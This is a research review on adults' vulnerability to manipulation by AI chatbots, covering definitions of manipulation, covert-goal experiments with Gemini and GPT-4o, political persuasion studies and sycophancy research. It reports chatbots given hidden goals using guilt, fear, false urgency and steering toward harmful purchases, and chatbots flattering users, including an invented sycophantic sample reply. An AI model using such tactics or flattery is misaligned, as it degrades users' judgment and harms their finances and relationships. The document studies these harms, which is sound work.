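# Adults' Vulnerability to Manipulation by AI Chatbots, and Whether Referral to Therapists Reduces the Harm

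## What counts as manipulation, validation and vulnerability

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce a plausible reply to whatever someone types. Chatbots include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, companion apps that play the part of a friend or partner, and products sold for mental health. Conversation with them can change what adults believe and do. In some cases a company or a private person has given the chatbot a goal that the user cannot see, and in others the chatbot agrees too readily with what the user says. A few reported cases involve delusion or suicidal crisis. The most familiar safeguard is referral, in which the chatbot directs the user to human help, such as a therapist (a professional trained to treat psychological problems mainly through conversation) or a crisis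 line (a phone, text or chat service where trained responders talk with people in acute distress). Whether referral reduces the harm depends partly on what the harm is, and researchers do not agree on the terms for it.

Estimates of how many adults bring personal matters to chatbots depend heavily on the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. About half of US adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. A chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, shows that one in ten use a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

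Surveys with broader questions report higher figures. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of US adults who use the internet use a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes, including role-play and advice on important life issues. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Part of the gap arises because the percentages are based on different groups, since Pew's tenth of all adults is about a fifth of chatbot users. The rest probably comes from wording. Someone who asks how to handle a quarrel with a brother may not think of that as emotional support, so Pew's figure is best read as a minimum.

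The Elon survey also suggests why people confide in a chatbot. Of the 1,000 social and emotional users surveyed, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone. 39% said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people. When someone confides only in a chatbot, nobody else can notice bad replies.

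### Forms of influence

Much of the recent experimental work on manipulation by chatbots uses a scheme from Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) bases its experiments on this scheme and also distinguishes manipulation from nudging. The table applies these terms to an invented example, a user who is thinking of cancelling a paid subscription.

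| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication | Any of the next three rows |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence | The chatbot lists what the user would lose and what a cheaper plan costs |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason | The chatbot suggests that cancelling would let the user's family down |
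| Deception | Manipulation that works by causing a false belief | The chatbot states, falsely, that the price doubles tomorrow |
| Coercion | Force or threats that take away the person's real options | The service locks the user's files until they renew |
| Nudging | A change in how the options are laid out, which leaves all of them open | The renewal page preselects the yearly plan |

El-Sayed and colleagues give a more exact test for whether a chatbot's output is manipulative. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what the user believes, prefers or does. It must do this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to degrade the autonomy or quality of the user's decision. Because the test includes "reinforce", a chatbot can manipulate someone even if it only hardens a view they already hold.

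Philosophers dispute several of these boundaries, including whether manipulation must be hidden. One influential view holds that it must, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are plainly manipulative and hard to miss. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, offers a chatbot example for testing the criteria, in which a health assistant looks through a user's purchases and tells them to be ashamed of a meal they ordered. The rebuke is open, so a definition that required secrecy would miss some of the crudest things a chatbot can do to a distressed user.

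Emotional appeals are also difficult to classify. If every non-rational influence were manipulation, graphic smoking warnings and most comfort would count as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this by allowing that good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account, but deciding which appeals to feeling are fair is harder. The status of nudges is unsettled too. Akbulut and colleagues place them outside manipulation, yet the 2024 scheme includes defaults and anchoring (an opening figure that skews later judgment) among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion. The standard hard case is a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate, knowing that a 10% death rate would put the patient off. There is no consensus on whether this is manipulation.

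### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Manipulation can harm a person in two ways, and most disagreements about how dangerous chatbots are arise because people have different kinds of harm in mind. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning or autonomy during the influence. Outcome harm is the result of the changed belief or action, such as lost money or a worse illness. In the DeepMind scheme, manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that used good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, which led to an eating disorder.

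A developer can check a chatbot's output for guilt-tripping before anyone uses the product, but outcomes vary between people. The same advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured process harm and outcome harm separately. For process harm, they counted manipulative cues in the chatbot's messages. For outcome harm, they compared users' changes in belief and behaviour with those of people who had only read information cards. In their tests of Gemini 3 Pro, the number of manipulative cues did not consistently predict outcome harm.

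Their outcome measure counts every change of mind, including those produced by honest arguments, which is why they call it persuasive efficacy. A large effect in such a study is evidence that a chatbot can change people's minds, but it does not by itself show that the chatbot manipulated them.

### Sycophancy when nobody intended it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than the facts or good judgment warrant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes in its definition between sycophancy about factual claims, judgments and feelings. Validation often accompanies sycophancy but is different. It means telling a person that their feelings, beliefs or actions are justified, which is sometimes true. If a chatbot tells a widow that her anger at the hospital makes sense, it is validating her. Whether the reply is also sycophantic depends on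 what the hospital did and on whether the chatbot endorses only her anger or also her plan to act on it.

Most research on AI sycophancy concerns factual or logical errors, and much less concerns the kind of reply that someone in distress is likely to get. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with chatbots openly giving way to a user's factual or logical error. Only 11 dealt with chatbots openly endorsing a user's emotions, whether or not the emotions were warranted, and five dealt with subtler forms, such as holding back feedback that might cause discomfort. Of the 106 experts surveyed for the paper, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify, especially when the deference showed only in tone or in softened criticism.

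Whether sycophancy counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. A human sycophant flatters for gain, but Ye and colleagues follow the usual convention for chatbots and treat sycophancy as a pattern in the output, without assuming a motive, because most studies cannot observe one. If manipulation requires intent, a chatbot that flatters by accident manipulates nobody. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) argues instead that a language agent's behaviour can be manipulative without intent, provided that the training objective systematically rewards the behaviour and it is not a stray error. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separate incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would earn it more reward in training, as it can when the reward is human approval. Intent also requires that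 one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will serve an objective. Klenk requires neither, and defines manipulation as influence that aims to work and is indifferent to whether it shows the person any reasons.

The DeepMind papers differ slightly on intent. The 2024 definition of a manipulative output leaves it out, whereas Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" getting around a person's capacity to reason. El-Sayed and colleagues list sycophancy among the features that build trust and rapport, separately from manipulative strategies such as threats and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment). They note that trust makes people more receptive to both honest arguments and manipulation.

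Klenk's criterion fits sycophancy closely but may be too broad, since a kind word to a grieving person may also give them no reasons for anything. The 2024 test handles such cases better, because it counts a sycophantic reply as manipulation when the reply misrepresents something or plays on a bias, and is likely to worsen the user's own judgment as a result. Much sycophancy will meet that standard, though some will be harmless politeness. Intent still matters a great deal for blame and liability, but a lack of intent doesn't reduce the harm to the user's judgment.

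### Three cases

Suppose a firm secretly instructs a chatbot to sell a risky investment fund. In the Elon survey, 41% of the social and emotional users had used AI to explore major financial questions, and Akbulut and colleagues tested a similar case by giving their model covert goals in conversations about finance. In one condition they told it to use manipulative cues. In another they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Even if every statement in the second kind of conversation were true, it would not count as rational persuasion on their definition, which requires transparent goals. That requirement seems right, because a user who doesn't know the chatbot is selling something can't discount its advice, as a customer could with an adviser known to earn commission. On the 2024 test, the hidden goal alone would not rule out rational persuasion,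 but leaving out the fund's losses probably would, because selective evidence can misrepresent a fund as much as a false figure can. The process harm occurs even if the user never buys the fund, or buys it and makes money.

In the second case, a user describes a plan to cut off a relative, and the chatbot praises it as brave and healthy. No one has set a hidden goal. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) treats excessive affirmation of a user's actions as sycophancy, but "excessive" needs a standard, and the chatbot has heard only one side of the story. The validation may be entirely warranted if the relative is violent, but probably is not if the quarrel was about a wedding invitation. One can still judge from the conversation alone whether the reply gave the user anything to reason with, such as a question about what happened or a mention of what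 the user would lose. Praise that offers none of this to someone who is angry and wants agreement is sycophancy, and plausibly manipulation, because it reinforces a decision by flattering the person who made it. The possible outcome harm is the loss of a relationship that the user may come to miss.

The third chatbot uses good evidence to argue a user out of a false belief. It changes the user's mind, perhaps more thoroughly than the other two do, without causing process harm. This holds even if it tailors the argument to the user, since El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent process harm in personalisation. It would cause process harm if it used jargon the user could not follow, which they regard as manipulation disguised as argument. A false claim to authority would also make the conversation manipulative, even though the user ended up believing the truth.

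Presenting evidence, as the third chatbot does, can correct mistakes but not delusions, which are fixed false beliefs that a person holds despite clear contrary evidence. Delusions can be a symptom of psychosis, a state of losing contact with reality that may also involve hallucinations or disorganised thought.

### Susceptibility and vulnerability

Susceptibility is how much a given exposure to a chatbot changes a particular person's beliefs or actions. It is not a defect in itself, since it also allowed the user in the third case to give up a false belief. Vulnerability is the person's overall risk of harm, which depends on susceptibility, the amount of exposure and what is at stake. A fairly sceptical woman who spends three hours a night discussing with a chatbot whether to stop her medication may therefore be at much greater risk than a very suggestible man who asks it for recipes. Studies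 that measure only how far a single conversation shifts opinion capture susceptibility but not the other two components.

The components also tend to rise together. In the study that Gawel reported, almost half of the generative-AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for help, compared with nearly a third of users overall. If distress also makes people easier to influence, which is a separate empirical question, then the most susceptible users are also the most exposed.

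Some influences on susceptibility to manipulation are lasting traits, while others are temporary states. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message. Personality is a trait and changes slowly. Grief and sleeplessness are states, and they can make a normally careful person easy to lead for an evening or a month. Mental health can be either, since a person may have a lifelong condition or a single episode. A questionnaire at sign-up could detect some of the traits but would miss nearly all of the states, including grief over a death a year later.

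Vulnerability also depends on the tactic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that trickery works best on people who are less equipped to see through it, while pressure works on people in financial, social or emotional desperation. A lonely accountant could see through the sales pitch for the risky fund and still give in to a companion app that reproaches her for logging off. It would therefore be hard to define a fixed class of "vulnerable users", and most adults would belong to it at some point.

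### Why adults are a separate case

Law and medical ethics presume that adults can decide for themselves, and the rules on consent build on that presumption. They presume the opposite of children, so a service can restrict what a child sees or inform a parent without first showing that this particular child reasons badly. Taking the same measures with a competent adult overrides that person's right to make their own choices, including poor ones. Adults also seek out persuasion, for example when they pay for weight-loss coaching because they want someone to push them.

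People can also be too quick to see manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Skwire's criticism of two economists who called various sales practices manipulative. Skwire suggests they did so because they found the buyers' choices irrational. Designers of chatbot safeguards face the same temptation. A user's decision to leave a marriage or join a strict religion after long talks with a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot manipulated them; the evidence has to come from the conversation.

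The definitions also apply to safeguards. A chatbot that invents an emergency or makes a user feel guilty to get them to call a therapist is manipulating them, even if the result is good. Most philosophers accept that preventing a grave harm can outweigh that wrong, and a suicidal crisis is the most obvious case where it might. In acute psychosis, the presumption that adults can make their own decisions may not hold for a time, because the person may be unable to weigh the decision at all.

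## Chatbots instructed to influence adults

Researchers can test how much a chatbot influences adults by writing a goal into its system prompt, the instructions that users do not normally see, and having adults talk to it. In two such experiments, participants did not know about the goal. Other experiments tested political persuasion, where the goal was easier to guess, and in one of them participants knew it in advance.

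### Policy, money and health

In nine studies published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 adults in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered three topics, and each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some rated their support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements.

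About a third of the participants then read information cards. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had been given a covert goal, such as getting them to move money into the risky fund. For about half of this group, Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards the participants gave their view again and decided whether to commit real money. They could give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group or try a supplement, or stake a small extra sum ($1 in the US, £1 in the UK) on the funds they had chosen.

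The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading. The effects would probably have been larger if the cards had been balanced.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Among card readers whose first choice of fund went against the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Among those who talked to the chatbot with manipulative instructions, 327 changed sides and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or 3.44, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In the chatbot group 65% changed sides, compared with 35% of the card readers, so the chatbot group was a little less than twice as likely to change sides, even though the odds ratio is above 3.

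| Outcome, compared with cards | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: changed sides | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Policy: held the same view more strongly | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Policy: gave money | 1.25* | 1.25* |
| Finance: changed sides | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Finance: held the same view more strongly | 4.76 | 3.53 |
| Finance: staked money | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Health: changed sides | 1.42 | 0.79* |
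| Health: held the same view more strongly | 1.04* | 0.73 |
| Health: gave up money for a trial | 1.16* | 1.02* |

*The 95% confidence interval includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

The chatbot affected what people did with their money much less than it affected their opinions. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot staked some of the extra sum, compared with 52% of those who read cards. For policy and health, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

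In health, the chatbot given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on this subject, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made it follow its instructions too rigidly. But the health cards, which posed as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. They strengthened the existing preference of 58% of the relevant readers, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The manipulative chatbot did so for 59% in health and 49% in finance. The large ratios in finance are therefore due in large part to weak cards, and the low ratios in health are poor evidence that people are safe from chatbots on that subject.

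The researchers also used a second language model to label eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the chatbot had manipulative instructions and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. In simulated conversations, where a language model played the user, the figure was 22.3% with the goal alone and 1.9% when the chatbot was instructed simply to help the user decide. A goal alone seems to prompt some of these tactics. The rates are approximate because the labelling model was about 95% accurate on clear cases but only 57% accurate on a set of hard ones.

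The link between cues and influence is loose, most clearly in these policy conversations. The manipulative instructions more than tripled the rate of cues, but neither belief nor behaviour differed significantly between the two chatbot conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, and attacks on an out-group with more. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting. Manipulative instructions are still not harmless, since they produced more change than the goal alone on both measures of belief in health and on one of the two in finance.

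### Choices with a wrong answer

In the Gemini experiment, neither fund was a wrong choice, so a change of mind was not in itself a harm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed tasks in which one option was plainly best for the user. They randomly assigned 233 adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o and to decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, with three scenarios each.

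The purchases were a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a clothes-shopping site. For each, one option fitted the stated needs and budget. The others were a product that probably did not exist, one loaded with costly extras, and one with a low price but hidden recurring fees. The emotional scenarios concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The best option was to deal with the problem constructively, and the alternatives were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

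The neutral agent had instructions to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden target among the harmful options, and its prompt set a reward of 100 points for steering the user to that option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The strategy-equipped agent had the same target and scoring, plus a list of eleven tactics from the psychological literature, such as flattery and guilt-tripping.

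| Share of decisions that moved | Neutral | Manipulative | Strategy-equipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

For the manipulative agent, the harmful shifts correspond to odds ratios of about 4 for purchases and 5 for emotional problems, relative to the neutral agent. These ratios aren't comparable with the Gemini figures, because the neutral agent was trying to help and part of the difference between the two agents reflects how much it helped participants.

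The list of tactics made almost no difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough, but this slightly overstates the result, because even the plain manipulative agent was given each participant's personality scores and told to reason about their vulnerabilities. The goal-only condition in the Gemini experiment is a cleaner test, and its results for policy and finance support the same conclusion.

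In Sabour and colleagues' study, the manipulative agent raised the rate of harmful shifts by nearly the same amount for purchases (33 percentage points above the neutral agent) as for emotional problems (30 points). They conclude that people are easier to steer on purchases, but harmful shifts were more common on purchases even with the neutral agent.

Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. Among those who discussed purchases with the manipulative agent, 87% called it helpful and 13% remarked on signs of influence. With the strategy-equipped agent, 29% remarked on such signs, which suggests that overt tactics may alert people to the manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, at most 10% did so with either agent. The researchers did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

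### Facts and political opinions

The political experiments are large enough to compare the effects of different methods of persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

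The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Personalising the models, by giving them the participant's own reasons or training them on details such as age and party, added 0.43 points on average.

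In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile worked significantly better, and they suggest that the teams may have meant different things by personalisation. A companion app that can draw on months of a user's confidences would be personal in a stronger sense than the messages in the political experiments.

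Many of the facts the chatbots used to persuade people were wrong. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since Llama 3.1 405B became no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to fabricate information. The errors seem more likely to be a by-product of making so many claims. Under the DeepMind test, misrepresenting information can make an output manipulative even if nobody planned it, so some of these conversations were probably manipulative.

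Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found similar results for elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. They had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted candidate preference by more than video advertisements typically do. Facts and evidence, including arguments about policy, worked better than arguments about the candidate's character, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2025). In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the study measured the chatbots' influence when their goal was disclosed, but not the effect of hiding it.

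The rule about facts may not extend from opinions to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after talking to models that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, though its effect was still large, at 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, was a mixture of all the approaches, including emotional appeals and anticipated regret. The chatbots appear to have worked mainly by getting people who already agreed with a petition to sign it, an effect that an opinion scale would not detect.

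### Human persuaders and newer models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots moved opinion more than every group of people tested, including experts, which suggests that they do more than make persuasion cheaper. The experiments used text conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026, with models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person. Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and were competing for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots moved opinion by about 14 points in the two experiments that included the debaters.

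Most of the chatbots' advantage came from writing more and faster. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the chatbots did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI. Participants were poor at spotting errors. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

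A chatbot was also more persuasive than people when asking for money. Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a fundraising firm each asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the chatbot raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. However, all the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do better.

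Newer models are probably more persuasive, though the increase is hard to measure because the experiments differ in design. The 2025 experiments suggest that size alone matters less than training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times the computing power would add 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second model pick its most promising replies, so a firm or fraudster would not need access to the best system.

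### From the laboratory to ordinary life

King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the Gemini results, that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Several features of the experiments probably exaggerate what one conversation can do. The funds and supplements were invented, so participants had no experience or loyalty to weigh against the chatbot's advice. In the policy studies, participants could not leave the browser window to check what they read. Sabour and colleagues asked people to choose on behalf of an imaginary user. People have little reason to resist a chatbot's advice when they can lose at most a few dollars, whereas someone deciding about a pension would presumably take longer and ask other people.

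Payment also matters because it helps secure participants' attention. In the 2025 political experiments, participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they were not continuing just to get paid. They had already signed up for a study, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it is hard to engage people who have not signed up in a fourteen-minute argument by text.

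Other features of the experiments point the opposite way. The chats were short and mostly one-off, whereas a companion app may talk to the same person every night. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with current physical or mental illness, and no ethics committee would let researchers talk participants into serious harm. The experiments are therefore most informative about a single conversation with a fairly healthy stranger over something minor. They are weak evidence about a long relationship with someone in distress, and could overstate or understate a chatbot's influence there.

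One reply to the complaint about small stakes is that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society, as Akbulut and colleagues argue. In their policy studies, 12.1% of participants who read cards gave money, compared with 14.7% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot. If that difference is real, it would mean 26,000 extra donors among a million users, assuming that all of them have the conversation. The argument is stronger for commerce than for politics, because rival campaigns can both use chatbots and partly cancel each other out, while a company that steers its own customers towards a bad product may face no opposition in the chat.

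The effects on opinion shrink over time but do not disappear completely. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 political experiments kept between 36% and 42% of the original shift. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. The longest follow-up was in the contest with human persuaders. After five to ten months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was undetectable. The effect on giving was gone when the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. None of these studies tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.

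The two experiments with hidden goals could not measure how long their effects would have lasted, because the researchers told participants the truth at the end. The duration may not matter much for many decisions. Someone persuaded for only a few minutes can buy a fund or send money in that time, and they still have the loss when they no longer believe what persuaded them.

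## Chatbots that agree with the user

In the experiments with hidden goals, researchers decided what the chatbot should argue for. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions but still tends to tell users they are right. This tendency comes partly from training, and features such as memory can strengthen it.

### Why chatbots agree

After a chatbot's initial training on text, developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its replies. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare or score replies, and the developer adjusts the model to write more of the kind that raters prefer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to this training. If raters give slightly higher marks to replies that call a plan sensible than to replies that point out its flaws, training will reward agreement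 as well as accuracy, even though nobody asked for this.

Many people seem to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 US adults talked briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one was neutral and one challenged them, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming version. They were more likely than people who chose another version to say that their chosen version understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

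However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people enjoyed a chatbot less, and thought it less useful, when its instructions made it more sycophantic than a standard model. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Commercial pressure may keep chatbots agreeable without making them more agreeable over time.

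Memory can add to the agreement that training produces. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) from MIT and Penn State had 38 US college students use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks for anything they would normally ask a chatbot. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then described ten personal conflicts to five models from 2025. The conflicts came from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had made a mistake.

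Each model replied without any history, then with a student's full conversations, and then with a short profile of the student drawn from those conversations. The profile imitates the memory feature of commercial chatbots. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
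| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three models, the short profile raised agreement far more than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Conversation length alone may also matter, since long, unrelated conversations with no details about the student raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. On political topics, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini moved towards a student's views only when they could infer those views accurately.

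The sample was small, and commercial memory features may work differently from the researchers' version. But most tests of sycophancy use a single message with no history, so they may understate how sycophantic chatbots are with regular users. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the increase.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The most detailed comparison with human judgment is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. Between March and August 2025 they tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three sets of messages:

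- 3,027 general requests for personal advice
- 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked if they were in the wrong, and where the community had decided that they were
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

For the advice requests and the harmful acts, GPT-4o labelled each reply according to whether it explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The researchers then calculated the share of approving replies among those that took a clear position. On the advice requests, Reddit users and professional advice columnists approved in 39% of such replies. The models' rate was 48 points higher, or about 87%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes, where the human rate is zero by design, and approved of 47% of the harmful acts.

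The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be an average of these three results, which would make it a gap in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely", which understates the difference on the advice requests, where the models were more than twice as likely as humans to approve.

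The measure also excludes about 70% of replies to the advice requests, from both models and people, because they took no explicit position. The average does not show how widely the models differed. On the harmful acts, Cheng and colleagues recorded approval rates from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

### One quarrel and two replies

One of the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues used in their experiments concerns a man whose wife is six weeks pregnant. At Christmas, in his brother's house, he quietly tells his parents and later his siblings about the pregnancy. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news from her husband and cries for the rest of the holiday. The man asks whether he was in the wrong.

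A sycophantic chatbot might reply, "You did nothing wrong. Of course you wanted to share this, and you were careful about whom you told. You can't control how other people react, so don't let it spoil your happiness."

A non-sycophantic reply might be: "It's natural that you were excited, and you did try to be discreet. But she lost a pregnancy three weeks ago and found out about yours in her own home, with no warning. Your parents could have waited a week. It might help to tell her you're sorry about how she heard."

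Both replies accept the man's excitement, but they differ in how they judge what he did. Only the second mentions how the day looked to his sister-in-law or what he could have done instead. In live conversations studied by Cheng and colleagues, their sycophantic chatbot likewise raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages.

They ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes like this one and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions as justified or unjustified. The table compares those who received approval with those who received disapproval.

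| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying its stated source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chats, ratings differed by about one point on a seven-point scale for being right and half a point for making amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. When the chatbot had disapproved, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% when it had approved.

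Participants preferred the replies that made them less likely to apologise. They rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source 6% to 9% more on most measures. Participants' stated likelihood of returning for similar advice was 13% higher. Training a model on ratings like these will make it more sycophantic.

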